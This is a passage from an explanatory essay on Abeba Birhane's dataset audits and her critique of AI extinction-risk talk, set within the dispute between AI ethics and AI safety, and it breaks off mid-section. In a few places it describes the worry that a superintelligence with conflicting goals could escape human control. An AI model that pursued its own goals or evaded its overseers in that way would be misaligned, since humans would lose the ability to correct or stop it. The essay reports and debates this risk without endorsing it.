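# Abeba Birhane's criticism of AI extinction-risk talk and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

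## Abeba Birhane and the division between AI ethics and AI safety

Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist who founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which examines AI systems and their data for harm to people. She is also a prominent critic of the attention that researchers, companies and governments give to the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity. Her criticism is part of a wider dispute between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and on who is accountable for them. AI safety covers research and advocacy on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control as AI grows more capable. People in both fields want AI to turn out well for humanity, and in September 2025 Birhane drafted a joint appeal at the Vatican with several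 leading safety researchers. The two communities still disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which dangers deserve attention now.

Birhane came to this dispute through empirical work, and the work explains a good deal about what she accepts as evidence of harm.

### The Tiny Images audit

Birhane received her doctorate from University College Dublin in 2022, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *People* page. About halfway through the doctorate, her interest moved away from cognitive science. She told the MacArthur Foundation, which helps fund her lab, that she had come to care more about "AI systems that have real consequences on actual people in the real world".

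The first result of that change to reach a wide public was a dataset audit, a systematic inspection of the data that developers use to train AI. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined the big photograph collections from which computer-vision programs learn to recognise things. Researchers at MIT and New York University had built one of these, 80 Million Tiny Images, by taking nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and collecting pictures for them from image search engines. WordNet includes slurs, so slurs became category labels. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

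The creators took the dataset offline within days of the press coverage, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. By then it had more than 1,700 citations. They explained that nobody could realistically check 80 million pictures by hand, especially when each was only 32 pixels across. They credited the audit with bringing the problem to their attention, but journalists probably influenced the timing, since The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT acted after the technology site *The Register* alerted the university.

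Prabhu and Birhane showed what the dataset contained. Birhane explained how such contents could hurt people in a statement from Lero, the Irish software research centre where she was working. She argued that a face-recognition system that learns from insulting labels absorbs the prejudice in them, and that when a police force or an employer uses the system, people lose opportunities or are marked as criminals. The mechanism is plausible, but the audit did not identify a particular person harmed by a system trained on Tiny Images. Birhane also objected that the people in the photographs had never agreed to be there, an objection that does not depend on finding such a case.

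### How an audit works, step by step

Birhane next turned to datasets that pair images with text, which developers use to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a free collection of about 414 million captioned images from the web. They typed ordinary words into its search tool and found that "Asian", "Latina" and even "Aunty" brought up pornography. The search tool might have been at fault, so they also searched the captions directly. Of 34,516 entries whose caption contained "Desi", a term for South Asian people and culture, 34% also had a word from a short list of sexual terms in the caption or the web address.

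That count is crude. The word list included "hot" and "adult", and if the search matched parts of words, it would also have caught "photo" and "hotel". LAION's own filter rated most of the suspect "Desi" images as unlikely to be pornographic. Birhane and her co-authors took this as a sign that the filter was unreliable. It may well have been, but some of the error could have come from their word list. They said the task needed much more sophisticated methods.

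In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues tested the belief, then common among developers, that bad examples matter less as a dataset grows because the good ones outweigh them. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a successor about five times its size. Both datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The datasets came in 160 files, 32 for the smaller and 128 for the larger. The team drew 100,000 captions from each file, which gave 3.2 million captions from one dataset and 12.8 million from the other. They ran every caption through pysentimiento, an open-source program that estimates three probabilities: that a text is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three came out above 0.5. The team then worked out a failure rate for each dataset:

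Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions that failed) ÷ (captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298% of captions for the smaller dataset and 0.344% for the larger, which is about 15% higher. The authors reported a more cautious figure, a rise of nearly 12%, by comparing the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger. They estimated that the whole of LAION-2B-en contained between 7.9 and 8.6 million failing captions.

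So the larger dataset was worse, but it is harder to tell whether its size was the reason. LAION keeps an image only if a separate model scores the caption as a close enough match, and it relaxed that requirement slightly for the larger dataset, which Birhane and colleagues named as a possible cause. The classifier is another weak point. It rated a political line about President Biden's spending going to illegal immigrants as very probably hateful (0.902), but readers would disagree about whether that caption is hateful or an ordinary partisan headline. Birhane and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the test with different classifiers.

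They also found that LAION's image filter helped but did not solve the problem. Among the images it passed as safe, 0.24% still had captions that the classifier rated as probably hateful. They therefore recommended that dataset builders filter text and images together and publish the raw scores, so that each user can choose a cut-off, such as a strict one for illustrating children's stories. They released their own code and scores. Later researchers annotated the entire dataset rather than a sample in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), aiming to trace how its contents affect models trained on it.

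### Surveillance, companion apps and the lab

In 2025 Birhane and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere published a study in *Nature* that looked beyond datasets to how computer-vision research as a whole is used. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, the team examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers linked to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. The team also noticed that papers often referred to people as "objects", which makes the purpose of the research harder to see.

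Driverless cars that brake for pedestrians need "data about humans" as much as police cameras do, so the 90% figure measures how far the field concentrates on people, not the share of research that ends in spying. The fivefold rise bears more directly on surveillance, although some of it must reflect the growth of the field. Birhane said in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that people commonly assume only a small part of computer-vision research is harmful, but that "what we found instead is pervasive and normalised surveillance".

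In 2023 Birhane was a senior adviser at the Mozilla Foundation and appeared on *TIME* magazine's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. She served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and on the Irish government's AI Advisory Council. In 2024 she founded the AI Accountability Lab with just under €1.5 million. Trinity College Dublin said at the launch that the money came from the AI Collaborative (part of the Omidyar Group), Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund gave a further €199,978 for work on auditing methods.

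The AI Accountability Lab openly does advocacy as well as research. Among other aims, it seeks to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies" and to hold the responsible bodies accountable. Trinity gave examples of such harm at the lab's launch. One was an algorithm for allocating donor livers in Britain's National Health Service, which seemed to leave patients under 45 unable to get a transplant however ill they were. Another was a Danish child-protection tool that officials used without a formal evaluation and that turned out to give inconsistent risk scores.

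The lab's recent work applies the same approach to chatbots. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), on which Birhane is senior author, tested five popular apps that sell simulated friendship or romance: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a fixed script in each app, first signing up, then exploring the free features, then paying for a subscription and cancelling it. Two annotators independently marked up recordings of the second and third stages, looking, among other things, for "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users to the company's benefit and their own expense. All five apps had many, and the team counted 87 in one category, misleading or withheld information. The study records how the apps are built and does not measure their effects on users, though it cites several reported suicides linked to chatbots as a reason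 for concern.

These studies give a fair idea of what Birhane counts as evidence. Each starts with a system, a dataset or a body of research that already exists, so someone can inspect it, count what is there and say which people it harms. She and her colleagues often have to infer that last step, that a bad dataset or a manipulative design injures people, but they infer it from something others can check. Nobody can inspect a future AI that hasn't been built, and much of her disagreement with the safety field is about this lack of evidence.

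### How the two fields differ

Safety researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds humans across most of them. They fear that people will build a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human goals and then be unable to stop it.

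*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the difference between the fields as mostly one of emphasis. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself largely on the safety side, writes that ethics researchers concentrate on problems from present technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use, while safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Writers have often labelled these concerns "near-term" and "long-term", but Häggström thinks the labels have become misleading because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

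AI ethics and AI safety researchers differ in their methods as well as their questions. Birhane uses audits, patent records and scripted tests of products, and she publishes much of her work at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Safety researchers study, for example, whether a model can resist inputs designed to make it fail, or how its internal workings produce an answer. They also rely more on theoretical argument because they want to anticipate systems that do not exist yet. Many of them work at the companies that build the most advanced AI, which an ethics researcher like Birhane would see as a conflict of interest.

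Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors. FAR.AI, a safety institute, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. By comparison, the European programme that gave Birhane's lab €199,978 had €4 million in total, which it shared among 15 grantees chosen from more than 300 proposals. These figures cover only individual funders and institutes, and they leave out university salaries, public grants and companies' internal spending, so they can't show the ratio of funding between the two fields. But they help explain why ethics researchers might feel outspent.

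Many researchers fit neither label neatly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, found a vast range of safety work on immediate, practical problems with current systems, much of which does not depend on any view about extinction. Some funding also crosses the division between ethics and safety. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, first author of the *Nature* study on surveillance, had support from an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

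### The open letters of 2023

Insiders already knew about the division in November 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to safety research, joked in a talk that the two communities "despise each other". He admitted that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. Newspapers began covering the dispute a few months after the talk.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton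 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Häggström recounts the surge of complaints that followed. Critics objected that both letters directed the world's attention to a speculative catastrophe and passed over people whom AI was already harming. A *Nature* editorial that year asked everyone to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. This criticism of the May statement is accurate but a little harsh. The statement is a single sentence, which leaves little room for other concerns, and its preamble does mention "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" before explaining that the most severe ones had been difficult to raise in public. The signatories also did not divide cleanly by field, since they include the head of Google's centre for responsible AI and the AI ethics lead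 at Google Photos.

The company chiefs who signed were warning of extinction while racing to build the technology that might cause it. Some critics concluded that the warnings were meant to distract from the harm the companies' products were already doing.

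## Birhane's case against a focus on extinction

Birhane makes three claims about forecasts of AGI, superintelligence and human extinction: they lack evidence, they draw attention from people whom AI is harming now (the distraction argument), and they serve companies with money at stake (the industry-interest argument). None of these claims depends on what those company chiefs intended. Each could also hold without the others, since a forecast could be true and well supported but still distract people or make a company rich.

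Birhane seldom makes these claims explicitly about extinction. She writes mostly about exaggerated accounts of what AI can do and, more recently, about official talk of AGI and superintelligence. Readers therefore have to build her case against a focus on extinction largely from her arguments on related subjects, some of which apply better than others.

### Robot rights and human responsibility

The distraction argument appears early in Birhane's work, in a debate about whether robots should have rights. Some philosophers hold that if a machine ever had the kind of agency people have, refusing it rights would be prejudice in favour of biology. Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who teaches human-centred design at the University of Twente, rejected the question in *Robot Rights?* (2020). In their view a robot is something people make and use on other people, so it makes no sense to grant or refuse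 it rights. They wanted ethicists to work instead on biased software, exploited labour, lost privacy, and the people who design and sell such machines without taking responsibility for the results.

While Birhane was still a doctoral student, she and van Dijk made the argument to general readers in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*. They objected that the robot-rights debate diverts moral philosophy from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable groups.

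Birhane and van Dijk later worked out the legal side of the argument with the law professor Frank Pasquale and presented it in September 2021 at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) compares robot rights to corporate rights rather than human rights. The law treats a company as a person for some purposes, which gives the company rights and partly protects the people behind it when things go wrong. A robot with legal personality might protect its maker in the same way. To take an invented case, if a delivery robot knocked somebody down, the manufacturer could blame the robot. The three therefore wanted AI ethics to concentrate on limits for machines.

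Extinction scenarios also feature a machine that acts on its own goals, and Birhane is probably wary of them because of the same worry about who takes the blame. But the argument against robot rights doesn't apply well to extinction risk, because a machine can be dangerous without a mind or moral standing. And people who warn that a superintelligence could escape control usually want to restrain the companies building it, whereas legal rights for robots might shield those companies.

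### The WIRED essay of 2022

On 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Birhane and Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who also studies AI audits, published *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* in *WIRED*. Galactica was a tool for scientific writing that Meta had taken offline the month before. Enthusiasts were calling such models close to AGI, and some compared them to conscious beings. Birhane and Raji called this hype "not much more than a distraction from the actual harm".

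Their examples were mundane. Google had built BERT, one of its first large language models, into its search engine. When a user asked how to handle a seizure, the results included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, both of which doctors warn against. Birhane and Raji attributed this to language models' known difficulty with the word "not". The linguist Allyson Ettinger had found that a model completed sentences like "a robin is" correctly every time and ones like "a robin is not" wrongly every time. Galactica had also produced a "scientific paper" on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Birhane and Raji did not name anyone injured by the bad advice, and language models have improved a great deal since.

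Their main point, which doesn't depend on those particular errors, is that a model's makers credit a marvellous autonomous machine when it does something impressive and blame society or the data when it fails. Both explanations leave out the engineers' own choices. The Mozilla Foundation summed up the essay as saying that the people who built the technology must answer for its failures. The essay applies the concern behind the robot-rights papers to marketing.

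Birhane and Raji were objecting to excitement about AI rather than fear of it, and they did not mention extinction. Their complaint applies to extinction talk only if attention is scarce and the extinction debate uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms. This is plausible in some settings. A parliamentary committee has limited time, and a person whom a faulty algorithm has cut off from welfare payments will struggle to compete for it with a famous scientist warning about the end of the world. It is less plausible for the public as a whole, because worry about one danger of AI may lead people to take an interest in others.

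The argument also works only if the two problems have different remedies. A law requiring companies to submit their systems to independent testing before release might help with both. Even if Birhane is right about all of this, extinction would deserve some attention at the expense of other things if it were a serious possibility. So the distraction argument is not enough without the claim that the forecasts lack evidence.

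### Interviews in 2023 and 2024

Birhane spoke to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, in late 2023, about six months after the extinction statement and a couple of weeks after the British government's AI safety summit. She does not bring up extinction talk in the published interview, though it would have been a natural moment to criticize it. She called press coverage of generative AI "extremely super-hyped" and discussed models that produce made-up facts and face recognition that works worse on darker skin. In the United States, six people were then known to have reported being falsely accused after a face-recognition match, and all six were black.

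Birhane objected that Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta were shaping both the summit and the EU's AI Act. She compared this to "handing over cancer research to tobacco companies", which have an interest in hiding the problems. In 2024, in the Associated Press' *AI industry is influencing the world*, she said she had "zero confidence" that the industry would take her recommendations, because companies tend to act when the law requires it or when public anger damages their reputation.

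In these interviews, Birhane argues that companies that sell AI help write the rules for it and will naturally prefer rules that suit them. Birhane had not yet connected this argument about industry interests to forecasts of AGI.

### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

She made that connection in November 2025, two months after the Vatican appeal, in response to a budget speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had given in May. Von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

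The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter on 10 November in which scientists asked her to withdraw the statement. The first 73 signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They worked in fields from computer science to psychology and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatories.

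After a lengthy process, the Commission had disclosed that it relied for the forecast on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the opening of the letter, in which the signatories dismiss these statements as marketing. They attributed the statements to "profit-motive and ideology" and saw no data or formal proof behind them. They asked von der Leyen to retract the claim, check companies' marketing more diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence.

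The Commission said it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning had to stay flexible. This is much weaker than von der Leyen's statement, although she did say "approach" rather than "reach".

A press text that accompanied the letter, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, combines all three claims. It states that citizens already face discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harm, and that the President is instead promoting hype that serves the companies responsible. The text does not name the speaker, so these words can't be attributed to Birhane.

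The letter is convincing as a complaint about how the Commission works. The three executives sell AI or the chips it runs on, and a government ought to check a seller's forecast before basing policy on it. But the signatories showed only that the forecast had poor grounds, not that it was false.

The objection applies to extinction risk only if the best arguments for the danger, including those from researchers who have nothing to sell, are as weak as those three executives' statements. The arguments would also have to be weak for every date, since someone can reject von der Leyen's timetable and still worry about 2040. Critics who ask for rigorous evidence also need to say what lesser evidence would persuade them, because nobody can formally prove that an unprecedented event will happen, or observe it in advance.

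### What the hype costs

A week after the letter, Birhane and Kris Shrishak published a follow-up on the website Tech Policy Press, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had signed the letter. The follow-up uses the phrase "we warn in the letter", so Birhane evidently regarded the letter's position as her own too.

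They wanted to show that speculation had already influenced policy. Their best example is the Commission's AI Continent plan, in which officials say they expect the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". In another strategy, the Commission tells organisations to consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions.

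They then turned to the money and electricity that AI requires. The Commission's in-house generative AI project, GPT@EC, will cost an estimated €7 million over three years. It runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon Web Services and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Ireland is an example of what that could mean. Data centres used 22% of its electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency has warned that the country is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions target.

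These figures are less damning than they look. The cloud contracts began before ChatGPT existed and presumably paid for a lot of ordinary computing. Irish data centres store photographs and run websites as well as AI. Shrishak and Birhane also did not separate what the EU spends because officials expect AGI from what it would have spent on computers anyway. Their figures do show that the physical burden falls on particular places, and that a government which overestimates AI could make that burden much bigger.

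Shrishak and Birhane ended by telling policymakers to stop "peddling in unscientific discourse about 'AGI' and 'superintelligence'". Of these texts, theirs comes closest to an argument about extinction. If there are no scientific grounds for expecting a superintelligence, there are none for expecting it to kill everyone. But they left readers to draw that conclusion, and it would not apply to a catastrophe that needs no superintelligence, such as people using AI to help design a pandemic.

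### Evidence for promised benefits

Birhane also asks for evidence from people who make optimistic predictions about AI. Before the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, she discussed "AI for good" in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Companies and international bodies use that label for projects meant to reduce hunger or widen access to education. She thinks the label is mostly a way to improve the industry's image, and she compared the whole effort to "building a palace with rotting wood". She argued that ending hunger takes political will and negotiation, which software trained on biased data can't supply.

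She complained that governments were adopting AI and investing heavily in it on the strength of "potentials and promises", and that summits had hardly discussed whether empirical evidence for the benefits existed or how sound it was. But she praised small organisations that build AI tools for their own communities without advertising them as good works. In 2023 she had given Silicon Republic the example of Māori speakers in New Zealand who recorded and labelled their own voice data and built speech software to help revive their language.

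Her standard applies to optimists and pessimists alike, so it is hard to accuse her of simply disliking one group of forecasters. She also makes predictions herself. In the AI Now interview, she said she suspected it would take people a while to realise how far AI was altering society and making the rich richer. Unlike a forecast about superintelligence, this suspicion concerns systems that people already use. Still, she evidently thinks people may warn of a danger before anyone has measured it.

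Some of the harms Birhane worries about also affect society as a whole. According to Trinity College Dublin, she told an Irish parliamentary committee that generative AI is a "major threat" to truth and democratic processes. Her example was a fake video in which Catherine Connolly, then a candidate for president, appeared to withdraw from the election. The video drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it.

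Using the same rule for benefits and dangers creates a problem. A government that waits for proof of a benefit may lose some time, but if it waits for proof of a danger, people may get hurt first. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) recall such a case from another industry, the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug caused thousands of birth defects and deaths because the standards for testing drugs before release were too low. Safety researchers could use the same example to argue for precautions against AI that does not exist yet.

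### Industry influence over regulation

That paper is about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. It is the AI Accountability Lab's fullest treatment of the industry-interest argument, and it mentions thalidomide only in passing.

The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. The team had collected 25 of them because they dealt with the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw, then discussed their differences until they agreed or dropped the label.

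Birhane and her co-authors counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories. The mechanisms they counted include lawful activities such as lobbying, and the team had picked stories about AI regulation, where lobbying is to be expected. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had no mechanism in common. The team says it did not measure whether any of this changed the rules, but it still wants policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

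One of the 27 mechanisms is "hyping technologies", which the team defines as promoting what a technology can do on the basis of speculation, without evidence or conceptual rigour. An executive's unsupported promise of AGI would fit. The team also recorded the arguments used to justify capture and sorted them into 11 recurring types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. People also appealed to the national interest or to competitiveness. Extinction is not among the 11 types, even though one of the three periods included the British summit, which focused mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

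This fits Birhane's tobacco comparison better than it fits the extinction debate. Tobacco companies profited by hiding a danger, and the arguments the team found are mostly similar, claiming that rules are unnecessary and companies should be left alone. A company that warns of extinction gives governments a reason to regulate it. The industry-interest argument covers such warnings only if they benefit the company in some other way. They might attract investors by making its product sound powerful, or steer lawmakers towards distant dangers and away from copyright and privacy. The study can't rule out either possibility, because its readers noted only arguments that served to justify capture.

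If companies do profit from the warnings, that is a reason to trust their executives less, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real.

### Similar arguments in 2026

Some of Birhane's allies attack extinction talk much more directly. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, expressed scepticism about existential risk in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Gebru says executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, accuses the big companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, which goes beyond anything Birhane's team counted. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to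 Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) repeats the comparison between robot rights and corporate personhood.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch does not go as far as Birhane. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it says that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that AGI and superintelligence receive while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

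## Replies from AI safety researchers and what the evidence shows

Safety researchers have answered all three claims, but they mostly treat them as general arguments rather than as Birhane's. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, replied in *TIME* in 2023 without naming any critic. Häggström argues with Meredith Whittaker, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. A group of philosophers reconstructed the distraction argument from remarks by Gebru, Nick Clegg of Meta and others. None of them names Birhane, and some of their points apply only loosely to her version.

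### Public concern about present harms

Häggström considers it an open empirical question whether warnings about extinction reduce or increase attention to present harms. In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

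Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have gone down. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

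| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected it for the many hypotheses they tested. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the distraction argument. Its P value was just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the fall did not reappear in the larger June sample. In that sample, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

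The paper's title slightly overstates its results, but they are still evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is about right. A commentary from the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true".

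The experiments can't establish that much. Participants saw a few headlines once, and they could rate every danger as serious without giving anything up. Voters could worry about biased software as much as before while ministers spent their time on superintelligence, and a foundation could move its grants without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the Zurich result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

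### Money and legislators' time

Evidence about institutions is patchier. Häggström cites a December 2023 online analysis of what happened to AI ethics after extinction risk became front-page news that spring. Its author works in AI governance, closer to the safety side, and collected five kinds of evidence.

Policy offers mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British summit that November supports the critics more, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other bodies were already handling present harms.

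The analysis also covered Google searches and Twitter followers. Searches for prominent ethics researchers, including Birhane's co-author Deborah Raji, mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, extra interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. There was no clear effect for most topics. Several ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before.

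Funding held up too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no timetable. The author also drew a comparison with environmentalism, since worry about climate change does not seem to have made rich countries neglect air pollution. The author thought this parallel weak, because air pollution could have fallen even if climate change had taken attention from it.

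This evidence covers about eight months when ChatGPT was raising interest in every AI topic. Ethics groups gained money and attention, but they might have gained more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no way to check. The author concluded that the two sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues analysed the argument more formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw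 attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

They found the argument largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. Executives already had power long before anyone asked them about extinction. The group's main example on legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

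That example is weaker than it looks, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 only after lawmakers had spent time on it and passed it. The group also relies on the same 2023 analysis that Häggström cites, so the two papers are not independent support. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The group concedes that some distraction is possible. On some views of existential risk, cleaning abusive material out of training data would be an ineffective use of effort, whereas a researcher concerned with present harms might put it first. This concession matters more for Birhane than for most critics because she is best known for dataset audits.

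More recent evidence is mixed. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the reports of American state committees on AI with research papers on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports, but none covered the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research papers. At least in these committees, concern about that risk had not displaced attention to present harms.

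However, some large sums went to work on extinction risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes a leading argument for that risk, cites reporting that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million. This is far more than the ethics grants above, but it would count as diverted money only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on present harms.

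Campaigners may also have overestimated how much extinction messages motivate people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced sustained mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction do.

Birhane could reply that most of this doesn't address her best example. She and Kris Shrishak objected to European officials planning around the arrival of AGI, and those officials were hopeful rather than afraid. Nobody has tested whether hopes of AGI divert money and official time from dealing with present harms. The same person does sometimes express both hope and fear about AI, though. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than two years before the budget speech that Birhane and others asked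 her to correct.

### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes, so work on one often helps with the other. One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Less had been spent on Black patients' care, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that a far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal could be disastrous.

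The other cause Brauner and Chan name is competition without accountability. To be more efficient, the Dutch tax authority used risk profiles made with AI, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressure for efficiency to make companies hand important decisions to systems that nobody has tested properly.

Brauner and Chan's remedies include independent audits of AI companies, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions, and more public money for research outside industry. Birhane has asked for some of the same things. But in the Dutch case, officials could have prevented the harm by not using the system, without any research on controlling superintelligence. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

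### Whether companies gain from the warnings

Brauner and Chan reject the suggestion that the extinction statement was an industry ploy, replying that most of the signatories, including themselves, were academics who did not work for industry. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories partly supports this. It includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts, but also the president of Anthropic, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind and a co-founder of xAI. David Silver is listed under both a university and Google DeepMind, so the academic and industry groups overlap.

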